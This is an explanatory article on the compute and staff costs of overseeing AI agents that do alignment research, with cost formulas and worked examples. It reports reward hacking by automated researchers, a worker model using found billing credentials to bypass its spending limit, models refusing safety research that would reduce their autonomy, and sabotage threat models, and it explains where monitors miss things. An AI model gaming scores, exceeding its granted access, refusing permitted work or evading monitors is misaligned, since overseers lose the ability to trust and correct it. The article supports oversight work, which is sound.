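# The compute cost of overseeing AI systems that do alignment research

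## Why automated safety researchers need oversight, and what has to be paid for

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. People used to do nearly all of it, but AI agents now do some of the work. These agents are language models that can run programs and use other tools for hours with little help. Developers run other models to watch the agents and check their results. This oversight costs money, much of it for computation that could otherwise be used for more research.

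OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by agent usage, was using models at a rate that would cost an outside customer more than $600 a day. These figures cover all kinds of AI research, not only alignment. People still had to steer the agents, intervening at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

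### What an automated researcher does all day

An automated researcher is an agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe in detail how such agents work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failings of language models, including flattery, leaks of private data and deception.

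After four agents had compiled a survey of the published literature, five others worked in parallel on each failing. Each of the five read the survey and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, searched the web, ranked a few ideas, and wrote a short paper proposing the best one, along with the code for it. Once an automated reviewer had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on a single GPU (the kind of processor used to train language models), sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and posted the result on a forum that all five agents read. It then started again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had tried. This went on for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the agents submitted more than 150 attempts on deception alone, and Chen and colleagues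 remark that the agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them.

Suppose an agent reports a new training method that reduces deception, which Chen and colleagues define as a model, under pressure, stating something it privately knows to be false. The agent claims that the method closes 80% of the gap between a small model's original benchmark score and a perfect score. This figure is invented but plausible, since the best methods in the real experiment averaged 85%. The developer's cost of checking the claim depends on how much of the agent's day of work someone has to reread or redo.

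The worker is the model that does the research, and other models check it. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a developer who rents a model pays by the token. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, usually counted in tokens or dollars. The half hour of training the small model is a separate expense. Before it acts, the worker writes out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought. An overseer has good reason to read this, because Anthropic observes that when Claude Opus 4.8 tries to misbehave, the attempt still tends to appear in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of later models.

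### Why a developer may not believe the result

An automated researcher works to raise a score, and it can sometimes do so without doing better research. It could submit the same model repeatedly until random variation in the scoring produces a high score, or write training examples that copy the format of the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Anthropic caught some of its automated researchers doing it in both of its 2026 experiments. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's account of the earlier experiment, concludes that any use of such agents will require evaluations the agents cannot tamper with, and people who inspect their methods as well as their results.

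Sabotage would be worse. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines a scheming agent as one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Such an agent would have a motive to sabotage research meant to constrain it or its successors. In the deception example, it might choose a method that removes the clumsy lies a benchmark can catch but leaves the skilful ones, then report success.

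Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested for behaviour of this kind in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed four models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5) in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company, and gave them opportunities to do safety work badly on purpose. They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but human reviewers read a subset of these and judged every one they read a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to do the work, for instance when the research would reduce a model's autonomy. The developer loses some research when a model refuses, but can see that it has refused.

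The null result is weaker than it sounds. Those same two models could tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use when asked, and Souly and colleagues concede that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident it would go unnoticed. The four models are also older than the ones now doing the research.

The main argument of Bowkis and colleagues applies even to models with no bad intentions. They argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that models that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes. The small model in the example may have learned to dodge awkward questions, which could raise its benchmark score without making it more honest, and the worker may not have noticed. In most fields later experiments would expose the error, but in alignment a developer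 might discover it only after releasing a dangerous system.

Chen and colleagues chose their ten failings partly to avoid this trouble, because they could test fixes against benchmarks set in advance instead of relying on anyone's opinion. That makes the scores harder to dispute. But a better score on a deception benchmark may not mean less deception in use, and Chen and colleagues describe their evaluations as only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment.

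A developer therefore has to decide which models may check which. A trusted model is one that the developer judges unlikely to misbehave deliberately, and it is usually weaker than the worker. An untrusted model is capable enough that the developer cannot rule out deliberate misbehaviour. The label depends on what the developer knows, so a perfectly well-behaved model can be untrusted. The models best able to do research and to judge it will often be untrusted.

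### Four kinds of oversight, by what they consume

The lightest kind of oversight is monitoring by a trusted model. The monitor reads the worker's transcript (its reasoning, commands, code and the results) and flags anything suspicious. It reads much more than it writes, and a weaker model usually costs less per token than the worker does. In the deception example, it would read the script that builds the training data and the reasoning behind it, and flag a passage in which the worker planned to imitate the benchmark. It would not train or test anything. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use such monitors to review their own agents' transcripts after the agents have acted, with people then examining whatever is flagged. Other monitors inspect the worker's internal activity instead of its text. The first stage of the system in OpenAI's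 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) consists of small classifiers that do this at every token the worker produces.

In resampling, the developer has the worker redo a step, once or several times, before accepting one version. A second script for building the deception data uses about as many tokens as the first, at the worker's full price, and some model or person still has to choose between the two. The compute required depends heavily on the step. Rewriting a script takes only inference, while repeating the training run also occupies the GPU for another half hour. Resampling will probably help if the worker makes occasional mistakes, but a worker that has misunderstood what the benchmark measures is likely to misunderstand it again.

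In an untrusted-model check, another copy of the worker, or an equally capable untrusted model, reviews the work. The developer pays the same rate for the reviewer as for the worker. Such a reviewer could follow the argument of the deception paper, compare it with the code, and notice that the improvement came from a filtering step that the paper never mentions. Chen and colleagues relied on checks of this sort. One monitor, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read the code of each method before it ran, looking for forbidden data. A second monitor compared the short paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in substance or if the paper omitted a detail needed to reproduce the run. The first monitor was the same model as the worker, so it could share the worker's blind spots, and if the worker were scheming, the monitor might be scheming too.

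An audit examines selected work more closely after it is done, and can go as far as rerunning the experiments. An auditor of the deception claim would rebuild the training data, retrain the small model several times from different random starting points, and test each version on questions that were not used to develop the method. That takes inference for the auditing model, GPU time for the retraining, and probably a person's time to review the results, so a developer can hardly audit everything.

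OpenAI runs something like the investigative half of an audit. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists an investigative agent among the layers of its monitoring system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that when a cheaper reviewer flags something, this agent reads the available transcripts, reconstructs the order of events, and can write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. The incidents it looks for include an agent escaping its sandbox (the sealed-off environment it is supposed to work in) or entering a system without permission. Such an investigation could establish that the worker had cheated on the deception benchmark, but somebody would have to repeat the experiment to establish that the training method works.

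Researchers in AI control design safeguards meant to hold even against a model that is trying to defeat them. They have also estimated what these safeguards cost in money, for example in *Control Tax*.

### Costs that do not appear as compute

Compute figures, such as OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, leave out other things a developer has to pay for.

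Oversight can also delay work. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards causes no delay, but it may find problems late, and GovAI recommends that companies publish the time between an attack and its detection. A check before an action makes the worker wait. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the scoring program rejected any method that had not passed review, and each edit to the code required new approval. Those waits are short compared with a general halt. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. A later pause in training its most advanced models lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

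Oversight also takes human attention, which is scarcer than tokens. When OpenAI's system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The Tribune reports that during an incident in September, the monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. A response that fast is hard to manage unless somebody is on call. False alarms take up the same people's time, so a monitor that flags the deception worker's every odd remark may need a lot of staff time even if it uses little compute.

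The developer may also forbid some research outright. It might let the worker study deception in a two-billion-parameter model but not in the company's strongest one, where the answer matters more. This loss doesn't appear on the compute bill, because the GPUs are used for other work. OpenAI published figures that show this shift. In August 2026 it restricted Astra, then an unreleased model that the company thought might have critical hacking abilities, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the GPU allocation for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the drop. Total use hardly changed, although many experiments planned for Astra had stopped.

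## How the cost of oversight is calculated

The overhead ratio measures the compute cost of all four kinds of oversight. It is the compute a developer spends on oversight divided by the inference compute that this oversight covers. A developer who spends $100 running a worker and $20 checking its work has an overhead ratio of 0.2, or 20%.

Researchers rarely publish the figures needed to calculate the ratio. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, treat the missing figures as a gap in the evidence about systems that automate research, since a system may outscore its rival only because it used more compute for inference. They cite an audit showing that well-known papers on agent benchmarks almost never disclose inference cost. A developer can still estimate the ratio from list prices and a simple model of how an agent works.

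### The overhead ratio and the research budget

Write *s* for the share of the worker's activity that a check reviews, *t* for the tokens the check processes per unit of that work, and *p* for the price ratio, which is the checking model's price per token divided by the worker's. The check adds *s* × *t* × *p* to the overhead ratio *r*, and the whole ratio is the sum over every check *i* that the developer runs:

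$$r = \sum_i s_i \, t_i \, p_i$$

Tokens must be counted carefully because their price depends on what the model does with them. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the differences. Output tokens cost the most because the model generates them one at a time. Fresh input, which the model is processing for the first time, costs less. Cached input costs the least because the provider can reuse saved results from processing that text earlier. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) lists a fourth category, tokens that the provider writes into the cache for later use, which are priced separately.

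So *t* has to be a token count weighted by price. If fresh input costs a fifth as much as output, five fresh input tokens count as one output token. If *t* is 0.1, a check uses a tenth as many weighted tokens as the work it reviews, before any saving from a cheaper model. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) uses a similar count for agents that shorten their own histories. It adds together the fresh input tokens, a tenth of the cached tokens, and all the tokens that a separate summarising model reads. This formula leaves out output tokens, but an estimate of oversight has to include them because most of the cost of resampling comes from generating output again.

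The developer also has to decide which compute counts as oversight. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), coding agents designed statistical models that a language model could easily interpret, and a language model scored each design. Both the agents and the scoring used a lot of compute. The scoring was arguably part of the research, because the agents used the scores to decide which ideas to pursue. But some agents cheated by writing the answers to the scoring questions into the text that their models printed. The researchers exposed this by retesting the models on separate questions that were not used in the search, and that retesting was oversight. A developer who counted all the scoring as oversight would report a much higher ratio for the same work.

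Once *r* is known, the effect on a fixed budget follows. Let *B* be the budget and *R* the part left for research. Oversight costs *rR*, so *R* + *rR* = *B*, which gives

$$R = \frac{B}{1+r}$$

The effective research budget is the amount left for research after paying for oversight. With $1 million to spend and an overhead ratio of 20%, a developer gets about $833,000 of research and pays $167,000 for oversight, which is 16.7% of the total. The 20% is a percentage of the research spending alone, so subtracting 20% from the million, which gives $800,000, understates the research budget. OpenAI's estimate that its own monitoring amounts to roughly 20% of the inference covered is also an overhead ratio. If a company instead reported that oversight took 20% of its total bill, its overhead ratio would be 25%.

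### How often the monitor reads

The most important choice in designing a monitor may be how often it rereads the transcript. An agent works in turns, and at each turn it reads everything that has happened so far and then writes something new, such as reasoning or a command. A monitor can read the transcript once at the end, or it can reread it after every turn, which gives it a chance to stop the agent before any harm is done.

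In this example, a worker runs for 100 turns and writes 1,000 tokens in each. Output costs 1 unit per token, fresh input 0.2 and cached input 0.02. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices in the same proportions, at $50 per million tokens for output, $10 for fresh input and $1 for cached input, so the example's costs can be converted to dollars.

The worker writes 100,000 tokens in all, which costs $5.00. It also rereads its history from the cache before each turn. That history grows by 1,000 tokens per turn, from nothing before turn 1 to 99,000 tokens before turn 100. Over the 100 turns, the worker rereads 4.95 million tokens, which costs $4.95 and brings its total to $9.95.

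Now add a monitor that costs the same per token as the worker:

- If it reads the finished transcript once, it processes 100,000 tokens of fresh input for $1.00. That adds about 10% to the worker's bill.
- If it rereads everything after each turn and uses a cache, it pays $1.00 for reading each turn when it is new and $4.95 for going back over the earlier ones. The total of $5.95 adds about 60%.
- If it rereads everything after each turn without a cache, it processes 5.05 million tokens at the full input price. That costs $50.50, about five times the worker's bill, and leaves the developer with a sixth of the budget for research.

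All three monitors see the same transcript, but their costs differ because the amount of rereading grows with the square of the number of turns. In a run of 200 turns, a monitor that reads the transcript once would add only 7% to the worker's cost, which is already high because the worker rereads the transcript too. A monitor that rereads it after each turn would add 73% with a cache and nearly seven times the worker's cost without one.

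A monitor runs without a cache when the developer sends the whole transcript to a model afresh every time. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can add to the cost. One company's coding agents, running on Claude Opus, read 15.31 billion tokens and wrote 20.2 million, or about 760 tokens read for every token written. Caching cut the cost by 88.6%, so the same work would have cost almost nine times as much without it.

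A monitor can use less compute and still check a worker while it is running. It could reread the transcript after every tenth turn, which would add about 15% with a cache and 55% without, but the worker could then do up to ten turns of damage before anyone noticed. The monitor could instead read only the newest turn each time, which would take little more compute than reading the whole transcript once. But in the deception example, the worker might plan in turn 12 to imitate the benchmark and write the script that does so in turn 50. A monitor that saw only turn 50 would find what looked like an ordinary script for generating training data.

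Anthropic's *Pricing* also sets a limit on how long text stays in the cache, which is five minutes, or an hour for a higher initial charge. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues studied trained a small model for about half an hour per attempt. If an agent and its monitor sat idle that long on the five-minute setting, processing the history again would add to the cost of both. Caching may therefore save less money in monitoring research than in monitoring ordinary programming, where turns follow each other quickly.

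The example leaves out two things that raise the monitor's share. The first is tool output, the text that programs send back to the agent, such as file contents or test results. The worker has no cost for writing this text, but reading it adds to the costs of both the worker and the monitor. If programs returned as many tokens as the worker wrote, the three results would rise to about 13%, 75% and 6.4 times. Bai and colleagues followed a single run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn by turn and found that tool output caused several of the jumps in cost. They also found that rereading from the cache was the largest expense at every stage across 500 programming tasks, which is broadly consistent with the example.

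The calculation also leaves out the monitor's own reasoning. A monitor has to write at least a verdict, and everything it writes is billed at the output price. Writing just 100 tokens after each turn would add another $0.50, or 5% of the worker's bill. Reasoning at the same length as the worker would add 50%, not counting the cost of reading.

### How current prices change the example

The relation between output and fresh input hardly varies. OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's price list both put fresh input at a fifth of the output price for all of the companies' newest general models. Cached input varies more. It costs a fiftieth of the output price on GPT-6 Astra, a hundredth on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and a two-hundredth on Claude Fable 5.2. The same 100 turns come out as follows when the monitor costs the same per token as the worker:

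| Cached input (output = 1) | Models with this price | One reading at the end | Rereading each turn, cached | Rereading each turn, uncached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | GPT-6 Astra | 10% | 60% | 5.1 times |
| 0.01 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 46% | 6.8 times |
| 0.005 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 16% | 36% | 8.1 times |

Cheaper caching lowers the cost of having the monitor reread constantly. A single reading costs the same as before, but it looks more expensive relative to the cost of running the worker, which has fallen.

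Both companies charge 25% more than the fresh input price to write text into a short-lived cache. Including that charge for both models lowers the results at Astra's prices to about 9%, 55% and 4.5 times, so leaving it out makes little difference.

Long transcripts can also raise the price per token. OpenAI doubles Astra's input prices for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. A monitor that reads a long transcript all at once at the end could pass this threshold, even if most of the worker's own requests were short enough to stay under it. The developer could split the transcript, but the monitor might then miss a connection between the parts. Claude Haiku 5.5, a natural candidate for a cheap monitor, becomes five times as expensive once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. The transcript in the example is exactly that long, so adding a line of instructions would push the prompt over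 the threshold.

Other price differences lower the developer's monitoring costs. Both companies halve their prices for work that can wait, which suits a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards but not one that has to approve actions before they happen. Using a weaker model as the monitor can save more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth as much as Astra for output and fresh input, and a tenth as much for cached input. If Sol monitored an Astra worker and reread everything from a cache after each turn, it would add 7% to the worker's bill, less than Astra would add by reading the transcript once. GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much as Astra, so it could reread the whole transcript after every turn without a cache for 5% of the worker's bill.

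These comparisons assume that the cheaper monitor uses the same number of tokens. That is reasonable for the tokens it reads, since the transcript fixes their number, but less so for the tokens it writes. A model at half the price per token saves nothing on output if its reasoning is twice as long. Bai and colleagues gave eight models the same programming tasks, and two of them, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5.

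List prices are also an imperfect guide to a developer's real costs. Ding and colleagues report the objection that prices vary more than tenfold between providers and so cannot stand in for the cost of producing one more token. A company that runs its own models pays for chips and electricity, and the ratio of its real costs for two models could differ noticeably from the ratio of their list prices. Caching still helps such a company, because it avoids computation instead of earning a discount. In the second half of the coding-agent study, the same firm ran an open model on its own machines, and the cache supplied 86.4% of the input tokens.

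### The price of resampling, same-model checks and audits

The same formula applies to the other kinds of oversight. A monitor that uses half as much compute per token as the worker and reads everything once adds 5%, half of the 10% in the example.

Suppose the developer resamples one step in ten by having the worker produce three extra versions of it, each using about as much compute as the original. This adds about 30% to the worker's compute.

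An untrusted-model check by another copy of the worker is cheap by comparison, as long as the copy only reads. At the worker's price, reading all of the work once costs 10% of what the work itself cost, so reading a tenth of it adds 1%.

An audit that reruns a whole project costs about as much as the project did, so rerunning 5% of projects adds 5%. Together:

| Check | Share of work reviewed (*s*) | Weighted tokens per unit of work (*t*) | Price ratio (*p*) | Added to the worker's bill |
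|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-price monitor, one reading | 100% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Resampling, three extra draws | 10% | 3 | 1 | 30% |
| Same-model check, one reading | 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 1% |
| Audit by rerunning | 5% | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Total | | | | 41% |

An overhead of 41% leaves 1/1.41 of the budget, or 71%, for research.

Resampling accounts for nearly three quarters of this overhead, although it applies to only a tenth of the steps. Redoing a step takes ten times as much compute as having another copy of the worker read it, and the developer redoes each resampled step three times, so resampling one step takes as much compute as reading 30. Saving compute elsewhere would make little difference. Even if the monitor used no compute, the share of the budget left for research would rise only from 71% to 74%, whereas resampling half as many steps would raise it to 79%.

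Resampling a late step takes more compute than resampling an early one, because there is more history to reread. In the 100-turn example, resampling the first ten turns would add 16%, and resampling the last ten would add 44%. The 30% average holds only if the resampled steps are spread evenly over the run. The 41% total also excludes choosing among the four versions of each step. If a copy of the worker made that choice by reading only the four versions, without the history behind them, it would add another 4%.

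The audit figure could be too high or too low. A project usually contains many failed attempts, and an auditor who only wants to confirm the winning method need not repeat them. Chen and colleagues' agents made more than 150 attempts to reduce deception, and retraining the winning method once would repeat less than 1% of the training. Repeated retraining and new tests would require more compute.

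Costs also vary between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues had each model attempt each programming task four times, and the most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The expensive attempts were no more accurate than those of moderate cost, and they involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. If a monitor tends to flag this kind of repetition, the 10% of projects it sends for further checks may account for much more than 10% of the spending. The share *s* should therefore be a share of spending, since a share of projects could understate the cost.

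### Cascades

A developer can save money by running an expensive check only on work that a cheaper one has flagged. This arrangement is called a cascade, and OpenAI's monitoring system is one. However, the expensive check is then never run on problems that the cheaper one missed. Also running it on a random sample of the unflagged work partly fixes this.

Suppose a stage flags a fraction *f* of what it reads, and the developer passes on a random fraction *q* of the rest. The share that reaches the next stage is

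$$a = f + q\,(1-f)$$

If the first monitor flags 10% of the work and the developer samples 5% of the rest, the next stage receives 14.5% of the work (0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90).

Let *k*₁ be the cost of the first stage as a fraction of the worker's bill, and let *k*₂ and *k*₃ be what the later stages would cost if they examined everything. The overhead ratio of a cascade with three stages is then

$$r = k_1 + a_1 k_2 + a_1 a_2 k_3$$

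The first monitor uses half as much compute as the same-model reader would if each read everything: 5% of the compute spent on the work, compared with 10%. If the monitor reads everything and passes 14.5% of it to the reader, the two stages together use 5% + 0.145 × 10%, or 6.45%. Suppose the reader also passes on 14.5% of what it receives, to an investigation that uses as much compute as the work it examines. The investigation then covers 2.1% of the work and adds 2.1%, for a total of about 8.6%. Investigating all of the work would add 100%.

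The random sample accounts for only 0.45 points of the second stage's compute, and it lets the developer estimate how many problems the first monitor misses. Two real problems in a 5% sample suggest about 40 in all the unflagged work. The estimate is poor when problems are rare. If the first monitor had missed ten problems, a 5% sample would contain none of them about 60% of the time, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the monitor was catching everything. The method also relies on the second reader to recognise problems, and a copy of the worker may share the worker's blind spots.

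The formula can greatly underestimate the cost of a cascade if the developer measures the flagged share in the wrong unit. Suppose the first monitor flags one turn in ten, spread evenly across all transcripts. Nearly every 100-turn transcript will then contain a flagged turn. If the second reader needs the whole transcript to judge a flagged turn, it will read almost everything, and the cost will be close to 100% instead of 14.5%. The fraction *f* therefore has to be the share of text that the next stage will read. This problem doesn't arise if the monitor gives each transcript a single verdict, or if the second reader needs only a few turns on either side of a flagged one.

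### When experiments make up much of the bill

These figures all compare the cost of oversight with the cost of the worker's inference. Research also involves training and testing models, which can cost more than running the agent that plans the experiments. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents up to $500 per run to spend on improving a language model, and billed the agents' own inference separately. Claude Opus 5.5 spent $2,083.50 over five runs, about $417 each, on training the model, running it and generating data.

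Let *e* be the share of the total research bill that goes on experiments. If *r*ᵢ is the overhead ratio for the worker's inference and *r*ₑ the ratio for the experiments, the overhead on the whole bill is

$$r = (1-e)\,r_i + e\,r_e$$

Suppose the agent's inference had cost a quarter as much as the experiments, so that *e* is 80%, and *r*ᵢ is the 41% from the table. The monitor and the same-model reader don't repeat any experiments, so if only the audits do, *r*ₑ is 5%. The overhead then falls to 12.2% because the developer does the same amount of checking on research that costs more in total. That leaves 89% of the budget for research.

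If resampling a step means running its experiment again, the overall overhead rises to 36.2%, close to the original figure. Three extra draws on a tenth of the experiments add 30% to the compute used for experiments, and the audits add another 5%. A developer whose research is heavy on experiments can therefore read nearly everything the worker writes, but has to limit any oversight that repeats a training run.

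Meng and colleagues oversaw their runs mostly by reading. A separate monitoring agent followed each run as it happened. Three later audits, none of which repeated the training, looked for test questions in the training data, confirmed where the submitted model had come from, and used a language model to review the monitored agent's behaviour.

The monitoring agent also caught a worker, Claude Opus 5, bypassing the $500 limit. The worker had found the credentials used to pay for its own inference and begun using them to send requests to other models. It had spent only about $0.06 this way when the researchers stopped the run. If it had continued, part of the cost of the experiments would have been recorded as the worker's inference, and any ratio calculated from the two accounts would have been wrong.

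### When oversight covers only some of the work

A developer may monitor only some of its workers' activity. Coverage, *c*, is the share of that activity that is monitored, measured by spending. If *r* is the overhead ratio on the covered part, the overhead on all of the work is *c* × *r*. For example, if monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the work it covers, and it covers 60% of the work, the overall overhead is 12%. That leaves 89% of the budget for research, compared with 83% under full coverage.

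The 12% correctly describes the budget, but it could make a system with large gaps look efficient. Halving the coverage halves the overall overhead, and so does halving the compute the monitor uses on the activity it covers, so readers can't tell which happened unless the coverage is reported too. It also matters which activity goes unmonitored. If the developer has left out the longest and most autonomous runs because they take the most compute to monitor, extending the system to them will take more compute than the existing ratio suggests.

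## What experiments with automated alignment researchers cost, and how they were checked

Anthropic published two experiments in 2026 in which automated researchers worked on alignment problems for days at a time. Both reports give the agents' hourly cost but not the cost of checking their work. Other details of the second experiment allow a rough estimate of the checking cost.

### Nine agents on one problem

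Wen, Qiu and colleagues described the first experiment in April, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the single problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People will face a similar difficulty if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. In the main task, the student had to learn from the teacher's unreliable judgements alone which of two chat replies was better.

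The agents tried to raise a score called performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let *P*(weak) be the teacher's performance on a test, *P*(strong) the performance of a student trained on the correct answers, and *P* the performance of a student trained by the method in question. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

A method's PGR is 0 if the student does no better than the teacher, and 1 if it does as well as a student trained on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test right and a student trained on the correct answers would get 80%. A PGR of 0.23 then means the method's student gets 64.6% right, and a PGR of 0.97 means it gets 79.4%.

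Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of work in total. Compute and API calls (paid requests to the Claude models) cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 per hour of agent work.

The agents weren't obviously cheaper than human researchers. Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour in its later experiment. At that rate, two people working seven eight-hour days would cost $16,800, plus their GPU time. The agents achieved a much better score for a similar amount of money.

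The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the test data, some trained many versions of a model and kept whichever scored best by chance, and some inferred hidden answers from changes in the score between submissions. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

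The researchers relied mainly on keeping the correct answers out of the agents' reach and on testing the finished methods elsewhere. They tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming data that the agents had not used in their search. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. New test questions do not always expose a trick, however, because on the mathematics and programming tasks some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder questions set aside to catch them.

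The researchers also tested a method with a PGR of 0.78 on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was only half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's existing knowledge and that the method itself may be sound. Either way, a developer who tested the method only on small models would not have foreseen this result.

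Wen and colleagues do not divide the $18,000 between research and checking, so nobody can calculate an overhead ratio from it. They say they understood and verified the agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to devise them. They expect understanding and verifying solutions to become harder if developers reward agents only for results.

### Ten problems at $4 an hour

In the second experiment, from August, five agents worked on each of ten failings for up to 48 hours. Each method's half-hour of training ran on an Nvidia H200 GPU. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour in API inference, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers they hired.

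Those 28 researchers had all published on at least one of the failings, and they contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, so an idea cost up to $1,200. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failings after an average of 6.4 hours, in which five agents use about $128 of inference.

The comparison favours the agents because they could try again after every result, whereas the people could not see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so it is somewhat inflated. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

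Across the ten failings, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents also did better than their predecessors on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on a set of simulated conversations. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The comparison covers only the ten failings, so it does not show that the two versions are about equally well aligned overall.

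### Inference and GPU time

The $22 and the $4 cannot be compared directly because the April figure includes the cost of the GPUs that trained the student models, while the August figure covers only the agents' inference and leaves out the H200s.

The number of methods gives an estimate of what those H200s cost. The 50 agents in the August experiment produced 1,601 methods, an average of 32 each. At half an hour per method, the average agent used about 16 hours of GPU time for training. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), a GPU rental company's page, lists a price of $4.59 an hour, which makes the training cost $73 per agent. An agent that ran for the full 48 hours also used $192 of inference, so training accounts for 28% of the combined $265.

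Scoring the trained models also takes GPU time. Chen and colleagues allowed roughly 30 minutes for evaluation, so scoring could have used as much GPU time as training. They may also have reserved a GPU for each agent throughout its run, in which case they paid for it while the agent was reading and writing. The share of the bill that goes on GPUs depends on these details and on the price:

| GPU time per agent | At $2.29 an hour (spot price) | At $4.59 (standard price) | At $10.60 (large cloud companies) |
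|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours: training only | 16% | 28% | 47% |
| 32 hours: training and scoring | 28% | 43% | 64% |
| 48 hours: GPU reserved throughout | 36% | 53% | 73% |

A spot price is a discounted rate for spare capacity, which the provider can usually take back at short notice. All three prices come from Jarvislabs, which has an interest in making the large cloud companies look expensive. *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026), by Hyperbolic, another rental company, lists prices of $3.49 to $6.87 in July, shortly before the study appeared. At those prices, training alone would make up 23% to 36% of the bill.

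Training's share of the bill also depends on the date, because GPU prices have risen quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an estimate from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that H200 rental prices rose 160% between January and the autumn of 2026. If the $4.59 price rose at the same rate, the same training would have been about 13% of the bill in January.

All these estimates assume every agent ran for 48 hours, but an agent stopped earlier if its scores levelled off. An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, counts the methods for each failing, from 44 for reward hacking to 216 for flattery. That is about nine methods per agent for reward hacking and 43 for flattery, so some runs were probably much shorter than others. If the average run lasted 24 hours, inference would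 cost half as much, and training's share of the bill would rise from 28% to 43%.

With GPU time included, the August agents cost between $5.50 an hour (counting only training) and $8.60 an hour (assuming a reserved GPU) at Jarvislabs' standard price. Both figures are well below the April agents' $22, so the missing GPU time explains only part of the difference. The April agents probably used more GPU time per hour, since their training runs could last almost two hours and one of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trained 16 versions of the student and combined their answers. If their inference also cost $4 an hour, the other $18, or 82% of the total, went on experiments. But they ran on a different model and may have used tokens at a different rate.

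GPUs account for an even larger share of the cost when the experiments use larger models. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. Each agent had its own eight H100s, an older type of GPU, for a total of 16,128 GPU-hours per model. Even at an assumed price of only $2 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would cost about $32,000, or 80% of the total, compared with about $8,000 for inference at $4 per agent-hour.

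### Checks before and during scoring

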